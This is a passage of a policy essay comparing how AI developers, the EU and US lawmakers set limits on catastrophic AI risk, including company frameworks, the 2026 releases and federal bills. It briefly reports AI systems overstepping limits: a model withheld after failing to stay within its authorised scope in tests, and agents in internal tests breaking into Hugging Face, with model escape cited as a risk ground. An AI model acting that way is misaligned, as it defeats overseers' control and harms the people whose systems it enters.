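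The British system depends heavily on established good practice, which takes time to develop. HSE says there may be none for a new or little-studied hazard, so the regulator has to examine the options afresh. Ziosi and colleagues report that most AI risk management standards were written for narrower systems and that rapid change has prevented a stable scientific consensus. Good practice for AI safeguards may therefore be out of date by the time a standards committee agrees on it.

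The French rule handles this better, because each new system becomes the standard for the next. A developer would have to improve its safeguards with each more capable model. This is stricter than approving any model whose marginal risk is small. If a model had ten successors, each 10% riskier than the one before, every increase would look small, but the tenth successor would be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. The French rule would have stopped the first increase, but it would offer no protection if the original model was already too dangerous.

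### Using a limit that nobody can measure precisely

Koessler and colleagues conclude that AI risk estimates are too unreliable for a risk threshold alone to determine whether a company may release a model. They would use risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first state the likelihood and severity of harm it could tolerate, then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit and which safeguards would bring it back within the limit. Testers would then check for those capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk. Similarly, the NRC used the 1986 nuclear goals to shape its requirements for plants without making the goals themselves binding.

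This method still requires somebody to estimate how dangerous each ability is, but it has the advantage that they do so before a particular model is waiting for release. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it has found is acceptable. They also warn that a limit gives the company a reason to produce low estimates, and a company that chooses its own limit can also set a generous one.

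Other industries reduce this temptation by separating the two jobs. Behrens and Özcan found that in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk, and companies must show that they meet it. They found that AI companies mostly governed themselves.

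## What risk limits have AI developers set for themselves?

Most large AI developers have written down which abilities would make a model dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards, but hardly any have said how much risk they would accept once those safeguards are in place. Each company judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic revised their rules as their models approached the limits.

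### Limits on ability instead of risk

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it. They could define a threshold by the risk itself or by a model's capabilities, and developers have mostly chosen capabilities. Under a capability threshold, a company might have to add safeguards once its model can help a science graduate make a known chemical weapon. A risk threshold would limit how much the model may raise the chance that somebody succeeds in making one.

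Koessler and colleagues argue that risk thresholds are more principled but harder to evaluate. They are more principled because people care about an ability only for the harm it could lead to, and that harm also depends on who can use the ability. If a company states its limits for biology and hacking in the same units, it can also spend its safety budget where the money prevents the most harm. A company can also replace an outdated safeguard with a better one, as long as the risk stays under the limit.

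Nobody can reliably measure the risk a model poses. Testers can give it several hundred virology questions and count the right answers, but to estimate the chance of an epidemic, they would also have to know how many people want to start one and how well hospitals would respond. Anyone who sets a risk threshold must also decide how to weigh the harm against the model's benefits. A company can avoid discussing that tradeoff by listing dangerous abilities instead.

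Some rules rely on an even simpler measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. Developers know this figure before training starts, but it is a poor predictor of what the finished model will be able to do. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only to pick out models that need closer examination.

Capability thresholds have become harder to apply as models have approached them, which is when the answer matters most. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but it wrote in its log of policy changes that ruling this out was getting more difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports a similar problem in biology, where Anthropic's tests could neither prove a high risk nor exclude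 one.

When tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the company can act as if it has. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this, which subjects users to stricter safeguards that may be unnecessary. This is a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty, but it makes the threshold depend less on measurement and more on the company's judgement about when to take precautions.

### Five companies' rules

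OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement. A model's ability is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open new ones. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

That definition gives a severity but no probability. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and advises OpenAI's leaders on whether to release the model. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. One critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, approves of the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it very unclear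 what level of assurance would be enough.

OpenAI also chooses which dangers to track. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In 2026 OpenAI added a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which may define catastrophic risk differently. It kept the older framework for its own decisions.

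Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two cover AI help with chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for new ones. Another covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out damaging sabotage. The last covers AI that can automate or greatly accelerate research.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could help develop new weapons, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those it already uses for known weapons, and to cover more kinds of request. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry, under which even well-funded groups would be unlikely to jailbreak the model or steal its weights, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. The standard would probably require security at about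 the fourth of RAND's five levels, which should stop routine operations by leading state hacking agencies.

The threshold for research is the most mathematical. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the rate of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple every year, their combined effect grows ninefold a year (3 × 3). At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). Doubling the rate of progress therefore takes much more than doubling each researcher's output.

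The table compares these rules with those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, as each stood on the date shown.

| Company and version | What triggers safeguards | What counts as sufficient | What would stop release or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High or Critical ability in any of three areas | Safeguards that leaders judge to "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Inadequate safeguards stop release at High, and further development at Critical |
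| Anthropic, July 2026 | Any of four thresholds | Mostly, protections at least as strong as existing ones, plus a published argument about the remaining risk | Nothing automatic |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking and manipulation | A safety case that a company body finds adequate | An inadequate safety case stops general release |
| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help with a catastrophe on Meta's list | Reducing the risk to "moderate" | High risk stops release, and critical risk that Meta can't reduce stops development |
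| xAI, August 2025 | Requests on restricted subjects, such as biological weapons | Answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions in tests | Exceeding that rate stops release |

xAI's limit is the easiest of these to check because it is a number testers can measure. But it limits how often the model answers, which is a poor guide to risk because attackers can keep trying. The measured rate also depends on who writes the test questions and how hard testers try to get around a refusal.

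The other four companies' limits are closer to what people care about, but outsiders can't check them because each company decides what "adequate" and "sufficiently" mean.

### Scores below 25%

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI, compared 12 companies' rules with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The researchers scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, such as whether it states the most risk it will accept and whether it says in advance how strong its safeguards must be at each level of danger. They gave reasons and supporting quotations for each of the 780 scores.

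Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. A company that matched its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall by adopting commitments that at least one developer had already made.

The scores measure written promises, so a careful company with a vague document could score low. Grading also involves judgement, and a reader might weight the 65 criteria differently. The finding on risk tolerance is more reliable than the overall ranking, because anyone can check whether a framework gives a probability and a severity. The ranking is also out of date, since Anthropic replaced its top-scoring policy two months later.

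A company that doesn't state a risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it decides that its safeguards are good enough. It could accept a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of disaster from one model and 1 in 20,000 from the next, and truthfully report both times that it had found the risk acceptable. A written number would show that the limit had become five times looser.

### When a rival has already released one

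Some of these limits depend on what other companies do. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards". According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), the company would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards "more protective". Meta's limit has a similar effect. It reserved its critical level for models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, and a model can't uniquely enable something that a rival's model already makes possible.

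The argument for such clauses is based on marginal risk. If attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model protects almost nobody, and honest users lose the benefits. Marginal risk is the right measure of the effect of one company's decision because it includes only the risk that the release adds.

This reasoning becomes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models with equally good safeguards, and together they raise the yearly chance of a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Because an attacker needs only one model, the risk would stay close to 1 in 1,000 if any one company withdrew. Each company can therefore truthfully report that its own marginal risk is almost zero, even though the risk would fall by 99% if all five withdrew.

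Total risk can also climb over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. A rule that allows only small increases would have permitted all ten successive models in the earlier example, which together multiplied the risk by about 2.6. The SaferAI researchers warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together.

Companies can also compare their model against the wrong baseline. A rival's model gives attackers an alternative only if they can get dangerous help from it, and FAR.AI's tests showed that this is far harder with some leading models than with others. An equally capable model with much stronger safeguards therefore does little to justify releasing one with weak safeguards. The rival could also fix or withdraw its model later. The marginal argument is strongest when an equally capable open-weight model is already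 available, since nobody can recall it.

Marginal risk is useful to a company deciding about one model. But companies would also have to report total risk for a society to judge whether the risk from all the models together is tolerable.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that commitment. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, under the new policy the company would not stop developing a model it considered dangerous if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

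Anthropic's main reason was that total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. TuttoTech reports that its other reasons included unclear test results and the poor prospects for a strict US federal law.

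The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. He argues that it still broke promises people had relied on, and so made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. This loss of trust matters even if Anthropic is right about pauses, because a company considering whether to slow down needs to believe that its rivals will keep their word when doing so becomes difficult.

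In a follow-up under the same title, Zvi calls the new policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He also points out that Anthropic presents its industry-wide recommendations as what it would take to keep everyone safe, so by its own account anything less is not enough. Anthropic replies that one company can't make the whole industry safe. That is true, but it could still protect its own weights to the standard it recommends for others. It doesn't because of the cost of doing so while competitors do not.

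GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't follow, but raises the concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. According to TuttoTech, some observers fear that the risk will now rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals and grade its own progress towards them. It also publishes regular Risk Reports, which are meant to disclose a model's total risk even where the marginal risk is small. GovAI thinks these documents make the company more transparent, though they still rely largely on its own account. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has had the power to request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers.

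AI developers can change the limits they set for themselves. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. On 26 May 2026 it revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and two weeks later it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the revised threshold. Anthropic says the revision tracked the threat better. It published a marked-up copy, so outsiders can compare the wording, but they can't easily tell whether the model would have crossed the old threshold.

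### What decided the releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because the model was so good at hacking that the company wanted defenders to have it first. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns hacking, so the company relied on its own judgement and was more cautious than the thresholds required.

OpenAI's framework covers hacking, and rates a model Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached this level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by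 pausing work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and that it planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model.

Eleven days later, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company said that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that partly dated back to 2023, and that its new safeguards would be tougher, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework* reported. Old rules need revising, but a company that revises its limit while a model is close to it already knows what the model can do and how much a delay would cost.

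On 1 September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra*. Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the model's full abilities to a small group of testers.

The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI decides what that standard is and whether it has met it, so the company can end the halt whenever it is satisfied. Astra reached its first customers 27 days after the "cannot rule out" statement. The framework's highest threshold determined which safeguards OpenAI had to consider, but did not limit how dangerous a released model could be.

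OpenAI then held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of holding a model back when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards. Staying within one's authority isn't among the three abilities the framework tracks, so the decision probably wasn't based on a capability threshold. OpenAI had released a model at its highest danger level for hacking, then withheld the successor because of how it behaved. That can make sense if OpenAI had good safeguards against hackers but not against the model's own actions, but nobody could have predicted it from the thresholds.

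On 9 November, Anthropic published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the company's research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. Under its policy, progress the company expects counts as well as progress it has observed. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

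Crossing the threshold committed Anthropic to measures such as keeping comprehensive logs of its AI development, but not to a pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced that the company would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January. The company also put off the general release of some advanced models until its systems for detecting misuse improved, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay.

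Anthropic had gone public only eleven days earlier, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that Amodei called the delays costly. Giving up revenue when no rule requires it shows some caution. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he believes AI can be built safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

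But Amodei also wants the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying out a wait of only 14 days. As with its security recommendations, the company asks less of itself than it wants the law to require while its rivals are not bound by the same rules. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*, Amodei says Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is "not satisfied" with its progress by January, which leaves the company to judge whether it has done enough.

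## Who decides how much AI risk society accepts?

AI companies still mostly decide how much risk from their models everyone else has to live with. The European Union makes them set limits in advance and justify each release to a regulator. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks or to undergo audits. The US government has no law designed for stopping a dangerous model, though in June 2026 it used export controls to stop two. By December 2026 members of Congress had proposed several such laws, which differ in how certain a disaster has to be before the government can step in and in who makes that decision.

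### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". A model falls in this group by default if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for the European Commission that sets out one way to comply. Companies that decline to sign it must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

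Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a company first identifies the systemic risks its model could cause. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers of danger, based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the model has not yet reached, so that the company decides what it will do before the model gets there. The company also describes the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have already reached.

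The company must then explain why these rules keep both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. The overall risk is harder to justify. If a model carries ten separate risks of disaster, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1 in 10,000 a year. A company that would accept any one of these risks might struggle to defend the total.

The company also has to leave a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards, and for later gains in the model's abilities. Suppose a company would apply its strictest safeguards to a model that scores 80% on a virology test. If its tests have underestimated models by up to 6 points, and models usually gain another 4 points from better tools after release, it should apply those safeguards to any model that scores 70% or more. If testers found that the safeguards stop 99% of the risk, the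 company might assume they stop only 97%, which triples its estimate of the remaining risk.

The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". Two companies with the same evidence could therefore leave very different margins and both claim to comply.

A company that finds the risk unacceptable, or expects it to become so soon, has to restrict, withhold or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the whole assessment. If it finds the risk acceptable, it has to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risk is acceptable, how large a margin the company left, and what would make its reasoning fail. It also compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do, which is close to comparing residual with inherent risk.

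CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies still choose how much risk is acceptable. It says it is critical that they choose in advance, so that they can't adjust their tolerance to suit a model that is ready for release. This does restrain companies, but under the code a company could still revise its rules when a model gets close to them, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. It would have to record how and why it changed them and give the new version to the regulator, the AI Office, within five business days.

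The EU's AI Office doesn't approve models before they go on sale. A company has to submit its report by the time the model goes on sale, but the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the company sends a shorter version first. People may therefore have been using the model for three weeks before the AI Office reads the full report. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

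The code makes only one allowance for marginal risk, which is that a company need not protect a model's weights from theft if anyone can already download a more capable model. This is reasonable because nobody can take back the public model.

In a statement reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody there had the job of following developments at the frontier. They had assumed that the rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models would pass the computing threshold within a few years. A unit of 100 would have more than six people per model if it supervised 15 models, but each person would have to cover three models if there were 300.

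### State laws and the figure of 50 casualties

No American state has a regulator that can judge, as the AI Office can, whether a model's risk is acceptable. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead require developers to be open about their safety work and to report incidents, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. Illinois went further with SB 315, which Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes as the first state requirement for yearly independent audits.

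The laws in California and New York address catastrophic risk, which they define by deaths, serious injuries or major property damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. California's threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The same figures now appear in federal proposals.

They set a threshold for how bad a disaster must be, but not for how likely. British regulators also use a figure of 50 deaths for major industrial sites, but they treat a yearly chance of such an accident above 1 in 5,000 as intolerable. A law that requires only disclosure lets a developer release a model with a far higher chance of killing 50 people, as long as the developer describes the danger honestly.

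The line also leaves out harm spread across many smaller incidents. In the earlier example of ransomware gangs using an unprotected model, 225 attacks a year did $1 million of damage each. Even the total, $225 million, is less than a quarter of $1 billion.

Disclosure can still reduce risk, because customers, journalists and legislators can react to what a company reveals. But California narrowed what the public would see while the bill was in the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) noted that developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments for models they use internally, and would instead send confidential summaries to the state's emergency services office. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in internal tests, so this exemption from publishing covers some of the most important cases.

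The legislature also cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $500 million in yearly revenue takes in more than $1 million a day, so it will not delay a model just to avoid the fine.

If the law sets no limit on risk, an auditor can only check whether a company stays within the limit it set for itself. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which reviews state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed and that the ones that became law matched what companies already did. The states have therefore mostly made existing practice mandatory, which stops a company from doing less than its rivals but doesn't settle whether any of them does enough.

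### What the White House can do now

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using secret tests of hacking ability. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, reports that some officials had compared the planned oversight to the approval of medicines, but that the final text rules out any compulsory licence or clearance. Trump had dropped a nearly identical order in May after technology executives, including Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, lobbied against it overnight.

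Ten days after the signing, the government imposed the export controls that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) cites that shutdown and a restricted two-week launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as signs that the review already worked through informal pressure. The government had published no criteria or deadlines. She suggests that companies cooperated because resisting would probably have been worse for them.

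De Mooy accepts that governments should review such models before release, but she objects that a company can't tell what would get its model stopped. She points to export rules for encryption, which for decades stated the exact key length at which restrictions began, while the government kept its own methods secret. An AI rule could likewise list the hacking abilities that trigger a review without revealing the tests. But in October the government still had not released its framework, and outsiders did not know which models it covered, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

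Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* offers the less alarming explanation that the government had little to hide because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. If so, publishing the criteria would at least show how weak they are. Secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the government holds rival companies to the same limit on risk, and a limit that applies to only one of them is hard to defend, however strict it is.

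### Four ways to stop a model

Anthropic has shown members of Congress its own draft bill. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other part of the government could suspend it.

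The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict an AI model without a judge's approval. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the Secretary could issue an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover a company's internal use of the model as well as its release.

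Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed that a company should not release a covered model until an independent audit confirms that it meets federal standards (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency, would write those standards. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, for systems that have already caused a catastrophe.

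| Proposal | What would stop a model | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft bill | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| FRONTIER Act | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Cantwell's framework | The lack of an audit showing that it meets federal standards | Independent auditors, using NIST's standards |
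| AI Kill Switch Act | A catastrophic incident that the system has caused | The Secretary of Homeland Security |

The proposals differ most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is. Suppose tests can neither show nor rule out that a model would help someone make a new pathogen. Under Cantwell's framework, the auditor could not confirm that the model meets a standard on pathogens, so the company and its customers would have to wait. Under Anthropic's bill, the government could not prove an imminent risk, so the company could go ahead, and the public would bear the risk that someone uses the model to make a deadly pathogen.

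### How likely is "imminent"?

In ordinary English, an imminent disaster is both close and likely, but the worst risks from AI may be neither. If a model has a 1 in 500 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills more than 50 people, the chance in any given month is about 1 in 6,000. A judge might well decide that such an attack is not imminent. Yet the yearly risk would be ten times the level British regulators consider intolerable for an industrial site, and 200 times the 1 in 100,000 limit used in earlier examples.

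An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act used a different test. It would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Courts have long experience with the word "reasonable" in cases about negligence. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand explained one way to apply it. A person should take a precaution if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

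For AI, the precaution would be to hold back a model. Suppose a three-week delay costs its developer and users $100 million. If the feared attack would do $1 billion in damage, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of an attack in those weeks is above 10%. If the model might instead start an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and a regulator values preventing each death at $10 million, the harm is $1 trillion, and the delay is worthwhile at any chance above 1 in 10,000.

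The limits for the two cases should differ by a factor of a thousand, but an imminence test gives a judge no clear reason to treat them differently. A better statute would set a lower probability threshold when more people could die, as the British and Dutch limits for industrial accidents do.

A high bar for stopping a model has some merit, though. Governments can stop a model for bad reasons, such as a grudge against the company that made it. If Anthropic's tests were right, the bypass that led to the June shutdown gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models. Anthropic's draft bill would have required the government to prove the danger to a judge before the shutdown. A low bar would also produce many false alarms, because estimates of these risks can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. But Anthropic lost its two best models for almost three weeks, so it has an obvious interest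 in making the next shutdown difficult.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The proposal is also narrower than what Anthropic proposed in June. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* lists four kinds of catastrophic risk from the June document. The fourth is automated research that speeds up or worsens the other dangers, and Politico's description of the draft bill does not include it among the grounds for stopping a model.

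### Whom the bills would cover, and who would check

Anthropic's June proposals would cover only developers that build very large models and have either yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The aim is to spare small firms, which seems fair while only the richest companies can build the most dangerous models. But open models can catch up within months on some tasks, and training costs keep falling, so a firm too small for the law to cover could soon have a model as dangerous as the ones it was written for.

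Both Anthropic's bill and Cantwell's framework depend on outside evaluators. Under Anthropic's bill, companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The payment rule removes the most direct incentive to favor a client, but an evaluator that reports a client may still worry that the client won't hire it again. Having the regulator assign evaluators to companies would avoid this.

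It is also unclear what the evaluators would measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raises this problem with a federal plan that OpenAI published, which relies on tests for severe risks, measures of loss of control and a supply of certified assessors. None of these exists yet, and developing them would take years.

The same problem affects Cantwell's framework even more, because it makes release depend on an audit. If the law took effect before NIST had finished its standards, auditors would have to fail every model or pass models without knowing what to look for. Congress could avoid this by starting with tests that already work, such as paying skilled people to try to break the safeguards, and adding others as they become available. The House draft that the FRONTIER Act is based on would have given the government's AI testing centre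 $100 million a year, enough to at least start this work.

Cantwell's framework contains no legislative text, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A committee aide said penalties might be civil or criminal, but the details would come out in later discussions.

### The position in December 2026

None of these proposals had become law by the start of December. In November's elections the Democrats won majorities in both houses of the Congress that meets in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but Trump, who has dismissed calls to slow AI down, could veto it. If every member voted, the Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to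 override a veto.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new version would require audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so states could still be stricter. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports. If Congress passes a weak law of that kind, Californians could have less protection than they have now. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*, Senate Republican leader John Thune has drafted another bill on catastrophic risk with Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

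### Why not leave it to the companies?

The best argument for letting developers decide how much risk to accept is that they know the most. They have the models, the test results and the usage records, and they employ many of the people who understand them. A regulator that overrules developers may block a safe model or approve a dangerous one because it knows less.

But this argument conflates estimating how likely a disaster is, which takes expertise, with deciding how likely it may be before somebody has to act. That decision is a choice about what people should put up with, and expertise in AI is little help with it. An engineer may be the best judge of whether a dam will burst, but that doesn't entitle her, especially if she owns the dam, to decide how much danger the families below it should live with.

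Companies have tried to give the people who approve models some independence from the people who build them. At OpenAI, for example, an internal safety group may review a decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. Such a committee may well stop a careless release, but the public can't vote out its members, and it doesn't have to publish how much risk it was willing to accept.

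AI companies' advantage in knowledge may also be temporary. The experts who drafted Europe's code point to the UK AI Security Institute, which recruited staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by seeking them out, paying far more than government usually does and hiring quickly. A government that wants expertise can hire experts, but making a company answer to people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders is much harder.

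### Regulators, courts and insurers

A regulator answers to elected politicians, who can change its rules or replace its leaders. If AI were regulated like nuclear power and aviation, a legislature would set the limit on risk, a regulator would turn that limit into tests, and developers would supply evidence that their systems meet it.

Its weaknesses are political. People will blame an agency for approving a model that later causes a disaster, but few will blame it if delaying a model prevents the discovery of a medicine. That pushes it towards too much caution. Lobbying pushes the other way, as it did when Trump dropped his order in May. If the agency works in secret, voters can't hold it accountable because they can't see the limit it sets.

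Courts can be more independent. A judge hears both sides, gives reasons and usually has no stake in the result, so Anthropic's plan for court orders deserves serious consideration despite its high bar. But a judge decides one case at a time and needs a standard to apply. If Congress writes only "imminent", unelected judges will have to choose the acceptable probability themselves, and each may choose a different one. Courts may also be too slow, since a hearing that takes a month is little use when someone plans to publish a model's weights within days.

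Courts can also make a company pay for harm its model has caused. Two of the bills in Congress would let victims of AI-assisted hacking sue developers or the operators of AI agents. A company that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to compare the cost of each safeguard with the harm it prevents, even without a regulator telling it to. This should work reasonably well for a deleted database or a ransomware attack, if the victim can show which model was involved.

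Liability works badly for the largest disasters, because no company could pay for them. If a developer with $50 billion were liable for an epidemic that did $1 trillion of harm, it would go bankrupt after paying 5% of the bill. The developer would lose no more than if the epidemic had done $50 billion of harm, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger disaster.

Compulsory insurance is the usual answer when people can't pay for the harm they cause, as with car drivers. An insurer would charge more for a model with weak safeguards and might refuse to cover a model with none. For a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 billion loss, the premium would be at least $1 million, so a developer that cut the risk tenfold could save $900,000 a year.

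But insurers rely on records of past losses to price risk, and there is no record of AI catastrophes. They also prefer losses that don't happen all at once, and a universal jailbreak posted online could affect every customer of a popular model in the same week. Insurers would probably cap what they pay. The American nuclear power industry faced this problem in the 1950s, and Congress limited its liability so that private companies would build reactors. Above such a cap, the public carries the risk again, and insurers have no more right than developers to decide that it should.

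### Asking the people who bear the risk

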